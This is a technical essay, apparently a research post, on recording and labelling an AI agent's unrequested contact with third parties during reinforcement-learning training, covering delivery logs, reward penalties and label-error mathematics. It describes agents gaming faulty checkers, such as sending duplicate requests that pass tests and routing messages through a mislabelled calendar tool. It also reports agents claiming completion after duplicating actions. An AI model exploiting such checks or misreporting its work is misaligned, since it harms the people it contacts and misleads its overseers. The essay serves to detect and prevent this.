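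## Recording contact in the training environment

Developers who wrote the tools can easily keep an independent record of outgoing messages. A simulated `send_email` ends by putting the message in a recipient's mailbox, and one more line of code there can log the delivery. The observed label then doesn't depend on the tool author's annotations or the agent's account of what it did.

The developer sees much less when a tool runs on somebody else's server. Trofimov and Novikov discuss this difference in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*. A team that builds the agent and its tools together can establish each tool's properties as it writes the code, but a client of a shared interface such as MCP has only the information the interface carries. An operation that looks like one step to the caller, such as creating a calendar event, may also involve a whole workflow on the provider's side.

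If the developer runs the third-party server in a container, the server's traffic has to pass through a network the developer controls. If another company hosts the server, the developer sees only the call and the reply.

### Four kinds of record

**Simulated inboxes** give the most direct evidence. Every address in the environment belongs to an invented person, and the mail system writes an entry like this one when a message arrives:

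```json
{
  "run": "r-0412",
  "call": "c-17",
  "event": "delivered",
  "channel": "email",
  "recipient": "ana@supplier.example",
  "kind": "outsider"
}
```

The environment should record contact when a message reaches the simulated mailbox, rather than when the tool's code starts running. By then, the system has expanded any groups into their members, and messages to invented addresses have bounced, so attempted and delivered contact get different entries. However, the log covers only the channels the developer thought to simulate.

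**State comparison** compares copies of the environment's databases made before and after a run. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026), a test of agents on office software, copies every table and computes which rows the run added, deleted or modified. For a contact label, the relevant rows are new messages, comments, event guests and sharing permissions.

Comparing the environment's state before and after a run misses a post that the agent published and then deleted, even though outsiders may have read it. The comparison also misses any effect that isn't stored in a table, and it can't show which call caused a change unless the environment saves a copy of its state after every call. Pysklo and colleagues leave notifications out of their simulated services because the agent can't see them. That is reasonable for testing whether an agent can do office work, but it means that `create_event`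 sends no invitation email, so anyone labeling contact would have to infer the email from the new guest row.

Network logs can catch a shell command that bypasses the simulated apps. *SkillAudit* (2026), a system for testing add-on skills for agents, records requests to external networks and their responses alongside tool calls and file changes. But not all traffic is contact, because downloading a software package, checking a licence and searching the web all produce traffic without communicating with anybody. If the traffic is encrypted, the log may show only its destination and size, which are rarely enough to distinguish a lookup from a message.

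The log can also miss contact that does happen. Suppose the agent invites Ana to a meeting through a hosted calendar. The developer's network carries one encrypted request to the calendar company, whose computers then email Ana. That email doesn't pass through the developer's network, and a request to create an event without guests would have gone to the same address. The log also misses a message that the agent schedules for Friday if the run ends on Tuesday, because logging has stopped by the time the message is sent.

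With a hosted tool, the best remedy is probably a test account whose contacts are all mailboxes the developer owns. Ana's invitation then arrives in one of them. The agent could still type a stranger's address, so the account also needs a limit on which addresses it can send to.

**Stand-in services** are local copies of external services. Agent-Diff intercepts all network traffic from the container that runs the agent's code and routes it to copies of Slack, Google Calendar, the file service Box and the project tracker Linear. A `curl` command therefore reaches the same simulated Slack as a dedicated tool would. If a destination has no copy, the environment can block the request and record an attempt.

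The table shows how these records would treat four events.

| Event | Simulated inbox | End-of-run comparison | Network log | Stand-in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent emails Ana with the simulated mail tool | recorded | recorded | no outside traffic | not involved |
| The agent posts in a simulated channel with outsiders, then deletes the post | recorded, if channels log deliveries | missed | no outside traffic | not involved |
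| A shell command posts a file to a public forum | missed | missed | destination recorded | recorded, if the forum has a copy |
| A hosted calendar emails a guest | missed, unless the developer owns the guest's mailbox | missed | only the call to the calendar | recorded, if a copy replaces the calendar and logs invitations |

### What existing environments check

Several research environments already keep records of this kind, mostly to determine whether an agent completed its task. Almost none check specifically whether the agent contacted a third party.

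*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong et al., 2025) simulates customer service and divides the agent's tools into read tools and write tools. The retail agent has six read tools and seven write tools, the airline agent has six of each, and the telecom agent has seven read tools and six write tools. These types are much like `readOnlyHint`, except that the people who wrote the tools also assigned the types. The types don't identify contact, because the agent talks to the customer through conversation turns, not through tools.

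One of τ²-bench's checks compares databases. *UniACE* (2026) describes the environment as replaying a reference list of actions to construct the correct final state, then comparing the agent's result with it. Accounts differ on how much this comparison covers. Pysklo and colleagues write that the original τ-bench checks only the target state and ignores unrelated changes. In the telecom tasks, Barres and colleagues use only assertions about particular conditions, such as whether the customer's phone has service, so an unrequested change that no assertion checks would not affect the score.

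#### A duplicate request with full reward

AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps such as the payment service Venmo, checks for unintended changes. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) tested how well these checks work. In one task, the agent must request money from coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The tests check which tables changed and whether existing requests are intact, then use each new request's recipient to match it to an expected share.

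The correct solution sends three requests. Abrich repeated the last one, so one coworker got a second request and a second notification. The run still passed because matching by recipient merged the duplicate with the original and no test counted the requests. If the agent works for the user alone, the coworker is a third party, and the label misses the extra contact.

Abrich tried the same edit, repeating the last action, on 48 tasks built from 16 templates. The repeated action wrote something extra in five templates, and the tests detected it in three of them. In the other two, the tests wrongly passed six runs. With an added check on the number of new records, the tests rejected all six and still accepted the six correct runs.

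Three published training methods compute their rewards from AppWorld's tests, and all three would give full reward to a run that sends the duplicate. They report training on 90 tasks, the size of the released training set, which includes the dinner tasks. Abrich didn't train a model, so nobody has shown that agents learn to send duplicates from this reward. Agents do sometimes repeat the call unprompted. In AppWorld's published baseline runs, 29 of the 249 that created a payment request issued the same one twice. All 29 failed the tests, some for other reasons, and only six left two identical requests in the database.

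In WorkArena, the second environment in Abrich's study, agents fill in web forms. A script in the page sets a flag if they change a field outside the task, but submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag. When the check ran once after submission, all 36 valid runs with an unrequested field passed. In a later test, a modified version that kept the flag outside the page rejected all 12 runs with an unrequested field.

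A contact record should be stored where the agent's actions can't erase it. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) stores all its evidence this way, combining logs of every tool call with copies of the environment from before and after the run. The agents can't see the scoring rules while they work.

#### Environments with simulated email

*Gaia2* (2026) tests assistants on a simulated phone. The phone's apps include email, a calendar and contacts, according to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026). The checking program compares the agent's write actions with an annotated list, and the tool names and counts must match, so an agent that sends an unrequested email should fail the task. The program's verdicts matched the labels on 98% of 450 labelled runs. It doesn't check read actions, on the grounds that they change nothing in the environment, so a page request that leaked a password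 in its web address would probably pass.

Li, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *ClawsBench*, built copies of Gmail, Slack, Google Calendar, Docs and Drive. Their scoring programs check the databases for details such as who received an email. In the 24 safety tasks, harmful actions such as forwarding confidential data to an outsider can lower the score to −1, while doing nothing scores 0. With full instructions, agents still took unsafe actions in 7% to 33% of trials, depending on the model and the software around it. The scoring is close to the reward a developer would want, but somebody had to decide for each task which contacts were harmful.

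Agent-Diff uses a more general rule. Every change in the databases must match something the task calls for or involve a field explicitly excluded from the check, such as a timestamp. Any other change means the agent fails the task, so an extra Slack message would cause a failure even if nobody had anticipated it.

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines records of the agent's actions, logs kept by the simulated services, and copies of the final environment. If an action matches any of 125 forbidden-action rules, the safety score, and therefore the task score, becomes zero. These rules cover 86 of the 300 tasks, so they wouldn't catch an unrequested message in the others. A plain language-model judge missed 44% of the safety violations that the full system detected, which is good evidence for keeping the logs.

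#### Tests on real servers

Tests that use real MCP servers tend to avoid the problem. *MCPVerse* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes 552 real tools but no tasks for services such as Gmail and Notion, because automatic evaluation was too difficult. Tools for those services could still be available as distractors.

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) uses 36 real servers and restricts their network access to approved destinations. But the score depends only on facts in the agent's final answer, so an agent could post an unnecessary Slack message on the way to a correct answer and still pass.

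None of these environments appears to use MCP annotations for scoring. Meta's *MCPApp*, the component that connects MCP servers to the platform behind Gaia2, keeps the annotations and can restrict an agent to tools marked read-only. In the documentation, Meta recommends its own simulated apps over MCP tools for runs that a developer needs to reproduce.

### When a call times out

Suppose `send_email` delivers a message to Ana, but the connection fails before the reply reaches the agent. The agent sees a timeout and tries again. In Trofimov and Novikov's notation, adapted from their example of an invoice paid twice, the history is:

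```
attempt(a1, send_email)
externalize(a1, e1)      # Ana gets the message
observe(a1, unknown)     # the agent gets a timeout
attempt(a2, send_email)  # the agent retries
externalize(a2, e2)      # Ana gets it again
```

An `externalize` line records an event in the world, and an `observe` line records what the caller learned about it (confirmed, failed or unknown). "Unknown" describes only the caller's information, since the message either reached Ana or didn't. The contact label should follow the `externalize` lines, because a label based on replies would probably mark the first attempt as a failure and miss a real contact.

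*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) describes LIMBO, an environment that simulates mail, social posts, billing and three other services, and scores agents from a ledger of effects that actually happened. LIMBO can return the same timeout whether a request never ran, ran without its reply arriving, or is still in progress. The agents couldn't tell a message that had gone out from one that hadn't. Their first action after the timeout was the same in 87% of matched pairs, about as often as in two runs of an identical situation (82%).

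LIMBO's tools have descriptions modelled on MCP annotations, with read-only, destructive and idempotent hints but apparently no open-world hint. Only the programs that help agents recover from errors may read these descriptions, and scoring uses only the ledger.

Li also found that careful agents can make extra contacts. The six strongest models had instructions to do everything exactly once. When a write had gone through and only the reply was missing, they usually checked before retrying, and they duplicated the write in 0.5% of episodes. When the original request was still in progress, the check found nothing, and they duplicated the write in 56% of episodes. Across the experiments, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated something, so an agent's closing summary is poor evidence of how many messages it sent.

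The labelling program can make the same mistake as the agents if it checks too early. In LIMBO, a delayed request takes effect after 90 seconds in one setting and after 40 seconds to two hours in another. Searches of the Sent folder lag by two minutes. LIMBO lets all pending requests finish at the end of an episode, and a training environment should do the same before it computes labels. If the environment uses a simulated clock, it can also advance the clock to Friday and deliver the scheduled email.

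Undoing an action should not remove it from the record. LIMBO counts a double charge even if the agent refunds it, and a contact log should likewise count a deleted post. In Trofimov and Novikov's example, a supplier has already acted on an offer by the time the sender withdraws it.

With a hosted server, the developer may be as uncertain as the agent about whether a message was sent. Either could find out through a status query, or through a resend that returns the original outcome without sending a second message, but only if the server supports one of these. The November 2025 revision of MCP added experimental *tasks*, which give the client a handle for checking on a long-running call. Trofimov and Novikov note that the handle can be lost before it reaches the client, which leaves the client as uncertain as before. If the developer can't find out from the server and doesn't own the recipient's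 mailbox, the accurate label is "unknown".

### Combining declarations with records

An observed contact overrides any declaration, because a message in Ana's mailbox is there regardless of what the tool's author wrote. But a call that contacts nobody doesn't contradict `openWorldHint: true`, which means only that a tool *may* interact with outside entities. Counting such calls as disagreements would fill the review queue with calls to lookup tools declared open-world, such as Outreach's.

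| Declared label | Record of the call | Label to use | Next step for the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| no contact | delivery to an outsider | contact | review it now |
| contact | delivery to an outsider | contact | none |
| contact | no delivery, every channel covered | no contact | check the recorder if this never changes |
| no contact | no delivery, every channel covered | no contact | include it in routine audits |
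| either | timeout or uncovered channel | unknown | look for more evidence |

If it remains unclear whether an attempt contacted a third party, it is safest to leave the whole attempt out of training. Scoring it as "no contact" would give the agent a way to send messages without a penalty.

Declarations still help a developer decide which tools to instrument first. A developer with 200 tools and time to instrument 50 should begin with those declared both open-world and not read-only, then add the general-purpose tools and a random sample of the rest. The sample matters because a developer who instruments only the tools declared to make contact can never catch one falsely declared to make none.

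#### A disagreement about `create_event`

Suppose the calendar tool has both `readOnlyHint` and `openWorldHint` set to false, as in the twelve-tool table. The combined rule then labels all its calls "no contact". In the first week of training, the agent calls the tool 400 times, and the simulated mail system records invitations to outsiders from 21 of those calls.

The 21 calls count as contacts without waiting for the review. Somebody then checks the recorder by matching the call IDs on a few of the invitations, because the agent may have emailed the same people separately. If the IDs match, a reviewer reads the server's code and finds that it emails every guest on the list. The same function also runs when the agent moves or cancels a meeting, so `update_event` and `cancel_event` need new labels too.

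The tool's published hint may be correct, because a calendar can reasonably count as a private workspace under OpenAI's review rule. The developer can leave the hint alone and set the private `thirdPartyContact` field to `depends_on_input`. Labels from earlier runs also need correcting if the mail system wasn't yet recording invitations. The program can reconstruct those labels from saved guest lists, and the developer should discard affected runs that have no saved list.

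If the log had covered only `send_email`, it would have shown no deliveries from the 400 calls, and the declaration would have looked accurate. Agreement between the two labels is therefore only as reliable as the recorder's coverage. The developer can test that coverage before each training run by making a few calls with known recipients and checking that every delivery appears in the log.

### The cost of building it, and the risk of getting it wrong

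Li, Choe and colleagues give the best idea of how much work it takes to copy real services. Their copies of five services needed 198 routes (the addresses at which a program accepts requests) and 328 tests, which checked the copies' behavior against 169 recorded examples from real accounts. The researchers also fixed 11 recurring kinds of bug and documented 65 quirks of the real services. A developer who needs only a mail tool with a `send` function can do far less, but somebody has to maintain even a small copy as the original changes.

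Pysklo and colleagues reduce the work by copying only the behaviour of the real services that their tasks use. This works well for a fixed test. But during training, an agent tries things the task's author never expected, and it may well make a request that the copy handles differently from the real service.

Simulated tools can also return false reports of what they did. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) examined 34 state-changing tools in four test environments and confirmed seven defects. In the clearest case, a clinical tool returns a success message for each write although it is designed never to write anything, and the scoring program accepts that message as evidence. A mail tool with the same fault would produce a contact label for every email without delivering any, which is another reason to log deliveries at the mailbox.

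The differences between simulated and live tools that matter most for contact may not appear in the tools' replies. A simulated calendar that returns the right text but sends no invitations would teach an agent that adding guests bothers nobody. The agent could then act the same way on a live calendar, where the guests are real. To find such gaps, a developer can make the same calls to the simulation and to a live test account, using only guest addresses whose mailboxes the developer controls, and compare which messages arrive.

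## Writing the reward and calculating what label errors do to it

Once each call has a contact label, the developer can write the reward as the task score minus a penalty:

> reward = task score − λ × number of unauthorised contacts

The task score runs from 0 to 1, and λ (lambda) is the size of the penalty. Counting the contacts matters because, with a single penalty for the whole attempt, an agent that had already emailed one stranger could email ten more without losing any more reward. Counting messages is probably better than counting recipients, because otherwise the penalty for one message to a mailing list could outweigh everything else in the attempt.

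A contact is unauthorised when neither the user's request nor a standing permission covers it. For each call, the program therefore multiplies two values, each of them 0 or 1:

> unauthorised contact = contact × (1 − permission)

### Permission has to come from the task

Annotations can help only with the first value. In the table, the agent sends Ana the same email in two different tasks.

| The user's request | Call | `openWorldHint` | Contact | Permission | Penalty |
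|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tell Ana that Thursday suits for the delivery" | `send_email` to Ana | true | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Check whether I'm free on Thursday for Ana's delivery" | `send_email` to Ana | true | 1 | 0 | λ |

The two calls differ only in the request and the permission, so a rule based on annotations has to treat them alike, and so does a rule based on a perfect record of deliveries. An accurate annotation can establish at most that a tool cannot contact third parties.

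The task's author knows what the imaginary user wants and can write it down:

```json
{
  "request": "Tell Ana that Thursday suits for the delivery.",
  "may_contact": ["ana@supplier.example"],
  "user_agrees_if_asked": ["dispatch@haulier.example"]
}
```

The third field is for a simulated user who answers the agent's questions. If the agent asks whether it may email the haulier, the simulated user says yes, and the program then adds the haulier's address to `may_contact`. Any email the agent sent before it asked still counts as unauthorised.

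A list of addresses is a coarse form of permission because it doesn't limit what the agent may say to each person. The agent may tell Ana which day suits the user, but not the user's bank details. A language model could judge whether each message stays within the request, but it would add some errors. For simplicity, the calculations below assume that the permission value is always right.

It also helps to write tasks in pairs, one that allows the agent to contact a third party and one that doesn't. If every task that involves Ana allows the agent to email her, the agent can earn full reward without reading the request carefully.

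### A penalty, a hard failure or a reward for asking

Some scoring systems, such as Claw-Eval, cancel the whole task score after a forbidden action. This deters the action less when the attempt was already going badly, so it is not always stricter than subtracting a penalty. Suppose an unrequested email would raise the task score by 0.4. The table shows the total effect of sending it on two attempts, one that would otherwise score 0.5 and one that would otherwise score 0.

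| Rule | Misses | Effect if otherwise 0.5 | Effect if otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 1 | none | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Set the score to 0 | none | −0.5 | 0 |
| Subtract 1 | 20% | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Set the score to 0 | 20% | −0.32 | +0.08 |

A hard failure can't lower the score of an agent that is already failing, so any chance of escaping detection makes the email worth sending. The same is true after a first contact, when the score is already 0. Subtracting a penalty for each contact avoids both problems and is the better default. A developer who wants a hard failure can set the score to −1 instead of 0, though later contacts in the same attempt still wouldn't lower the score.

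Rewarding the agent for asking first has a different weakness. If each question earns a bonus of 0.2, the agent can collect it repeatedly, even by asking about contacts the user would never approve.

A small penalty for each question works better. If the penalty is 0.05 and an approved email adds 0.4, asking raises the expected reward only when the chance of approval exceeds 12.5%. The simulated user has to refuse some of the time, or the agent will learn that the user always approves.

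### What random errors do to the penalty

Let *m* be the label's miss rate among contacts and *f* its false-alarm rate among other calls. Suppose for now that the errors are random and equally likely on every tool. An unauthorised contact then costs λ(1 − *m*) on average, and a harmless call costs λ*f*. Training depends on the difference:

> λ(1 − *m*) − λ*f* = λ(1 − *m* − *f*)

If the penalty is 1 and the labels miss 20% of contacts and wrongly flag 5% of harmless calls, the expected penalty is 0.8 for a contact and 0.05 for a harmless call, a difference of 0.75. An unrequested email that adds 0.4 to the task score therefore still has an expected reward 0.35 lower than a harmless call that adds nothing.

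Small false-alarm rates add up over a long attempt. Twenty harmless calls would incur one false penalty on average, the same as one detected contact, so the agent would have a reason to make fewer calls. Limiting the penalty to one per attempt would be worse in this respect. About 64% of attempts with 20 harmless calls would incur it, and replacing one of those calls with a real contact would raise the figure only to 92%.

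The factor 1 − *m* − *f* also appears in research on *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks each answer and typically awards 1 or 0. A false positive there is a wrong answer that the checker accepts, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects. A missed contact corresponds to a false positive, because bad behaviour goes unpenalised, and a false alarm corresponds to a false negative.

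Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived how the share of bad answers, *p*, changes during training with such a checker:

> dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Here *J* is 1 − *m* − *f*, η is the learning rate, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* determines whether the share of bad answers grows or shrinks. If *J* is positive, bad answers eventually disappear. If it is zero, their share doesn't change systematically, and if it is negative, they eventually replace the good ones. The paper's experiments, which trained a small model to write Python, showed the same change of direction at zero.

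The threshold for *J* is higher with a contact penalty. In their model, a wrong answer gets no reward unless the checker errs, so any positive *J* discourages it. An unrequested email may improve the task score, so λ*J* must exceed that gain. With a gain of 0.4 and a penalty λ of 1, contact increases the expected reward once *m* + *f* exceeds 60%.

#### Tests with random errors

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions in a training set. Their model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B, a model from another family, collapsed with only 30% flipped. Both results appear in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers.

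The sources disagree on whether random errors worsen the final result or only delay it. Rad and colleagues predict only a delay, while *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that the model settles at a worse result. Gupta and Joshi trace much of the conflict to regularisation, an extra term that keeps the model close to its starting version. Rad and colleagues' prediction applies when that term is absent. When it is present, a weakened reward can't move the model as far from that version, and longer training may not make up the difference. A developer who uses regularisation should therefore expect some unauthorised contact to remain if the label is weak, even if its errors are perfectly random.

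### Correcting for known error rates

If the developer knows both error rates, a simple formula restores the right penalty on average. Let *L* be 1 for a marked call and 0 for an unmarked one:

> corrected label = (L − f) / (1 − m − f)

If the labels miss 20% of real contacts and wrongly mark 5% of harmless calls, a marked call counts as 1.27 contacts and an unmarked call as −0.07. These values average to 1 for a real contact, which is marked 80% of the time, and to 0 for a harmless call, which is marked 5% of the time.

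*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) gives this kind of correction for programs that learn to sort examples into two classes. It assumes that each label flips independently, that the probability of a flip depends only on the example's true class, and that the two error rates add up to less than 1. For contact labels, the second assumption means that every contact is equally likely to be mislabeled as no contact, whichever tool the agent uses.

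In *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, Wang, Liu and Li (2018) applied this idea to rewards. They proved that a standard learning algorithm still finds the best behaviour with corrected rewards, although it may need many more samples. Dividing by 1 − *m* − *f* magnifies the random variation along with the signal, and their upper bound on the number of samples is proportional to 1/(1 − *m* − *f*)². Compared with perfect labels, the bound is four times as high when *m* + *f* is 50% and 100 times as high when it is 90%. In their tests on five Atari games, correction with estimated error rates raised average scores by 84.6% with 10% noise and 80.8% with 30%.

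The correction needs more care in methods that compare each attempt with its group's average. The best-known of these, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), subtracts the average and then divides by the group's standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues point out that this undoes any correction that only shifts and rescales the whole reward, so they divide by an estimate of the noise-free standard deviation instead. In one test, accuracy was 75.7% with no correction, 75.4% with the ordinary correction and 77.9% with their version.

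Only the penalty in the contact reward is noisy, so correcting it changes its weight relative to the task score, and the division does not remove this change. In the example above, the correction raises the penalty from 1 to 1.33 and returns 0.07 for every call to offset the expected false alarms. The returned amount cancels out if all attempts make the same number of calls. A developer who has already chosen a large enough penalty may therefore gain little from the formula.

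Estimating the error rates takes a fair amount of checked data. El Mansouri and colleagues used about 750 correct and 750 incorrect answers, and by their bound the size of the correction could be off by about 18% to 24%, depending on the checker. The correction still raised one small model's accuracy on school mathematics from 52.5% to 59.2%. On programming problems, where the checker was much worse, the gains were at most 1.5 points.

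### Errors that belong to one tool

Annotation errors don't meet Natarajan and colleagues' condition. If a tool's author wrongly sets `openWorldHint` to false, the same error applies to every call to that tool, so the agent can find the tool and use it.

Suppose an agent can get a message to an outsider through five tools: `send_email`, `share_file`, `comment_on_issue`, `submit_form` and `create_event`. At first it uses them equally often. The author of `create_event` declared it closed, so the combined rule never marks its calls, and the miss rate is 20%. An unauthorised message adds 0.4 to the task score and incurs a penalty of 1 if the label marks it.

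| | 20% random misses | `create_event` never marked |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the other four tools | 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 | 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 |
| `create_event` | 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 | 0.4 − 0 = +0.4 |
| Average | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The two labels have the same miss rate and average reward, so you can't tell them apart by their overall error rate. With random misses, training discourages every kind of contact, but the fixed error makes it discourage four tools and favour the fifth, so the agent learns to put its messages in calendar invitations.

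The miss rate then changes because the agent's behaviour changes. Suppose each round of training halves the contacts through the first four tools and doubles those through `create_event`.

| Round | Penalised contacts | Unpenalised contacts | Total | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 50% |
| 2 | 20 | 80 | 100 | 80% |
| 3 | 10 | 160 | 170 | 94% |

A developer who watches only the penalties would see them fall from 80 to 10 and conclude that training was working, even though the agent now contacts outsiders more often.

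Raising the penalty to 10 doesn't help, because it lowers the value of contact through the first four tools to −9.6 but leaves `create_event` at +0.4. The correction fails too. With *m* at 20% and no false alarms, it raises the penalty to 1.25, so contact is worth −0.85 through the first four tools and still +0.4 through `create_event`. The average is −0.6, the same as with a perfect label, but the value is wrong for every tool. With separate error rates for each tool, the developer could see the problem but not fix it, because *m* is 100% for `create_event` and the formula divides by zero. That tool's label carries no information about contact, so the developer has to get it elsewhere.

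#### False alarms on web search

Now suppose that the agent can look things up with five tools, and that the author of `search_web` set `openWorldHint` to true but left `readOnlyHint` blank. MCP's defaults make it a writing tool, so the combined rule marks every search as contact. No task lists a search engine among the permitted recipients, so every search incurs the penalty. If a useful lookup adds 0.4, the values are:

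| | 20% random false alarms | `search_web` always marked |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the other four tools | 0.4 − 0.2 = +0.2 | +0.4 |
| `search_web` | 0.4 − 0.2 = +0.2 | 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 |

Random false alarms lower the expected reward of every lookup, but lookups remain worthwhile. A fixed error that always flags web search teaches the agent to stop searching the web. The false-alarm rate among its calls then falls from 20% towards zero, so the label appears to improve even though the agent is losing a useful skill.

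Fixed misses therefore become more frequent during training, and fixed false alarms become rarer. Both can do harm, but a developer who measures error rates only at the end of training is more likely to notice the misses.

#### Experiments with fixed errors

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of random and fixed errors. They trained models on sums of decimal numbers, where the right answer is easy to compute, and built faults into the checker. Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% mostly slowed learning.

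The results were very different when the checker accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model added it to reasoning that was mostly sound, and accuracy stopped improving at 64.3%. When it was "python", the model wrote fake program output with arbitrary numbers, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker.

Another faulty checker accepted answers that were merely close. Within about 50 steps, the share of wrong answers it accepted was close to 100%, much like the miss rate in the calendar example. Egashira and colleagues then removed half of the accepted range, leaving only answers on one side of the correct one. A low error rate before training doesn't guarantee safety, since this change lowered the initial error rate but made the final result worse. The model learned to err in the direction the checker still accepted.

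They also found that a rare behaviour can spread if it tends to accompany good answers, but tends to disappear if it accompanies bad ones. An agent that seldom sends messages through calendar invitations could therefore make a habit of it, especially if those messages help it finish tasks.

False negatives that followed a fixed pattern did less damage because the models found ways around them. When the checker rejected everything in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved normally. An agent with a second lookup tool can similarly avoid a wrongly penalised search. If `search_web` is the only source of current prices, the agent may learn to guess them instead.

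Wrong answer keys are another kind of fixed error. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Zhu and Kang attribute one earlier report of robustness to correct answers that had remained in supposedly wrong data. They also used a model's own wrong answers as the key, and according to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy fell by 1.5 points with 10% wrong answers and by 9.8 points with 100%. Neither a correction using the true error rates nor two techniques for stabilising training helped.

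In the best counterexample, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on 250 programming tasks whose original tests consistently accept some wrong programs, and compared them with models trained on much more thorough tests. After 400 steps, the models trained on the thorough tests were only 0.2 percentage points better on new tasks, and a difference above 0.75 points was unlikely. The original tests did reward some wrong programs, but the share of these programs didn't grow.

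I expect a mislabelled tool to behave more like Egashira and colleagues' keywords than like these tests. Each weak test accepts particular wrong programs for one task, so the model can't reuse the error on other tasks, but `create_event` is available in every task that involves an outsider. This is an inference. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of checkers for agents' actions, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

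### False penalties that every attempt shares

Some fixed errors cancel in methods such as GRPO, which compare each attempt's reward with the average across attempts at the same task. Suppose a task asks for today's price of a part, and all four attempts search the web once. Two succeed, so the task scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.5. A false penalty of 1 on every search changes them to 0, 0, −1 and −1, with an average of −0.5. The successful attempts are still 0.5 above average and the others 0.5 below, so the penalty doesn't affect training.

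The penalty no longer cancels out when attempts differ in how often they use the tool. If two attempts search and succeed, and two others guess, one of them correctly, the task scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0. A penalty of 1 point per search changes them to 0, 0, 1 and 0, so training reinforces the lucky guess. Similarly, an attempt that checks three sources loses 3 points, compared with 1 point for an attempt that checks a single source.

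The penalty also fails to cancel if the reward has a floor. If any marked contact set the score to zero, all four searching attempts would score 0 and the agent would learn nothing from the group. Comparing attempts with the average across different tasks would put most searching attempts below average, including successful ones.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) sometimes inverted every test result in a group, so that passes became failures and vice versa. Unlike a shared penalty, this reverses each attempt's position relative to the group average. If it happens with probability *p*, the expected signal is multiplied by 1 − 2*p*, so it shrinks but keeps its direction as long as *p* is below 50%.

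In experiments by Plesner and colleagues, one model's best score was 0.900 with clean tests, 0.891 with 10% of groups inverted, and 0.864 with 10% of individual attempts inverted. Most of these comparisons used only a few training runs. The researchers also drew new errors each time a task came up, so later correct groups usually outweighed an inverted one.

Annotation errors could reverse the order of rewards within a group every time. Suppose the agent needs a supplier's opening hours and can either search the web or send an unrequested message through `create_event`. With both annotation errors from above, the search receives a penalty of 1 and the message receives none. For this task *m* and *f* are both 100%, *J* is −1, and every repetition pushes the agent towards contact.

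### Choosing the penalty and keeping the label honest

The penalty has to outweigh what the agent can gain from contact. If an unrequested message can turn a complete failure into a full success, the gain is 1. With 20% random misses and 5% random false alarms, λ has to exceed 1/0.75, or about 1.33.

False alarms set an upper limit on the penalty λ. Each harmless call loses 0.05λ on average, so if a typical call adds 0.1 to the task score, a penalty above 2 means that making the call lowers the expected reward. In this example, a value of about 1.5 would satisfy both conditions. If no value satisfies both, the label needs to be more accurate before training starts.

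Very large penalties also weaken the training signal from the task score in GRPO. Suppose four attempts have task scores of 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the last one emailed a stranger. With a penalty of 1, success and failure among the first three attempts differ by about 1.2 standard deviations. With a penalty of 10, they differ by only about 0.2, so the agent learns to avoid the email but learns little about the task.

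#### Calls with an uncertain label

The safest choice is to leave attempts with unknown labels out of training. The group's average reward should then be calculated from the remaining attempts. If two of eight attempts have unknown labels, training compares only the other six.

The closest evidence concerns answers cut off by a length limit. Gupta and Joshi report that penalising these answers adds noise to the reward, and that leaving them out helps when the limit is short but not when it is long. With contact labels, if uncertain attempts are left out and most of them involve one tool, the agent never receives a direct signal about that tool and may keep using it as it did before training. The developer should therefore count the omitted attempts by tool and fix the label for any tool that accounts for many of them.

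#### Measuring the errors again during training

The miss rate can rise from 20% towards 100% during training, so an estimate made beforehand soon goes out of date. Wang and colleagues re-estimated error rates during training by collecting repeated rewards for the same action and treating the majority as the truth. This works for random errors, but a wrong annotation produces the same wrong reward every time, so the method would give an error rate of zero.

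The developer needs an independent source, such as the observed labels from the environment's records. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and ran the more thorough tests on them. This check took little compute and was a good guide to where false rewards would later appear. A developer can similarly run the untrained agent, compare declared and observed labels for each tool, and repeat the comparison at intervals. Most of the sample should come from unmarked calls, since that is where the misses are, and any tool whose use is growing quickly should get extra checks.

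If using observed labels at every training step is impractical, the developer can use them on a random share of steps. In the calendar example, checking a random 10% of steps lowers the average value of a message through `create_event` only from +0.4 to +0.3. Checking half of them lowers it to −0.1, which is enough to discourage such messages. A larger penalty also helps, because each contact that the annotation misses now has a chance of being caught. With a penalty of 5 for contacts found in a check, checking 10% of steps also gives −0.1.

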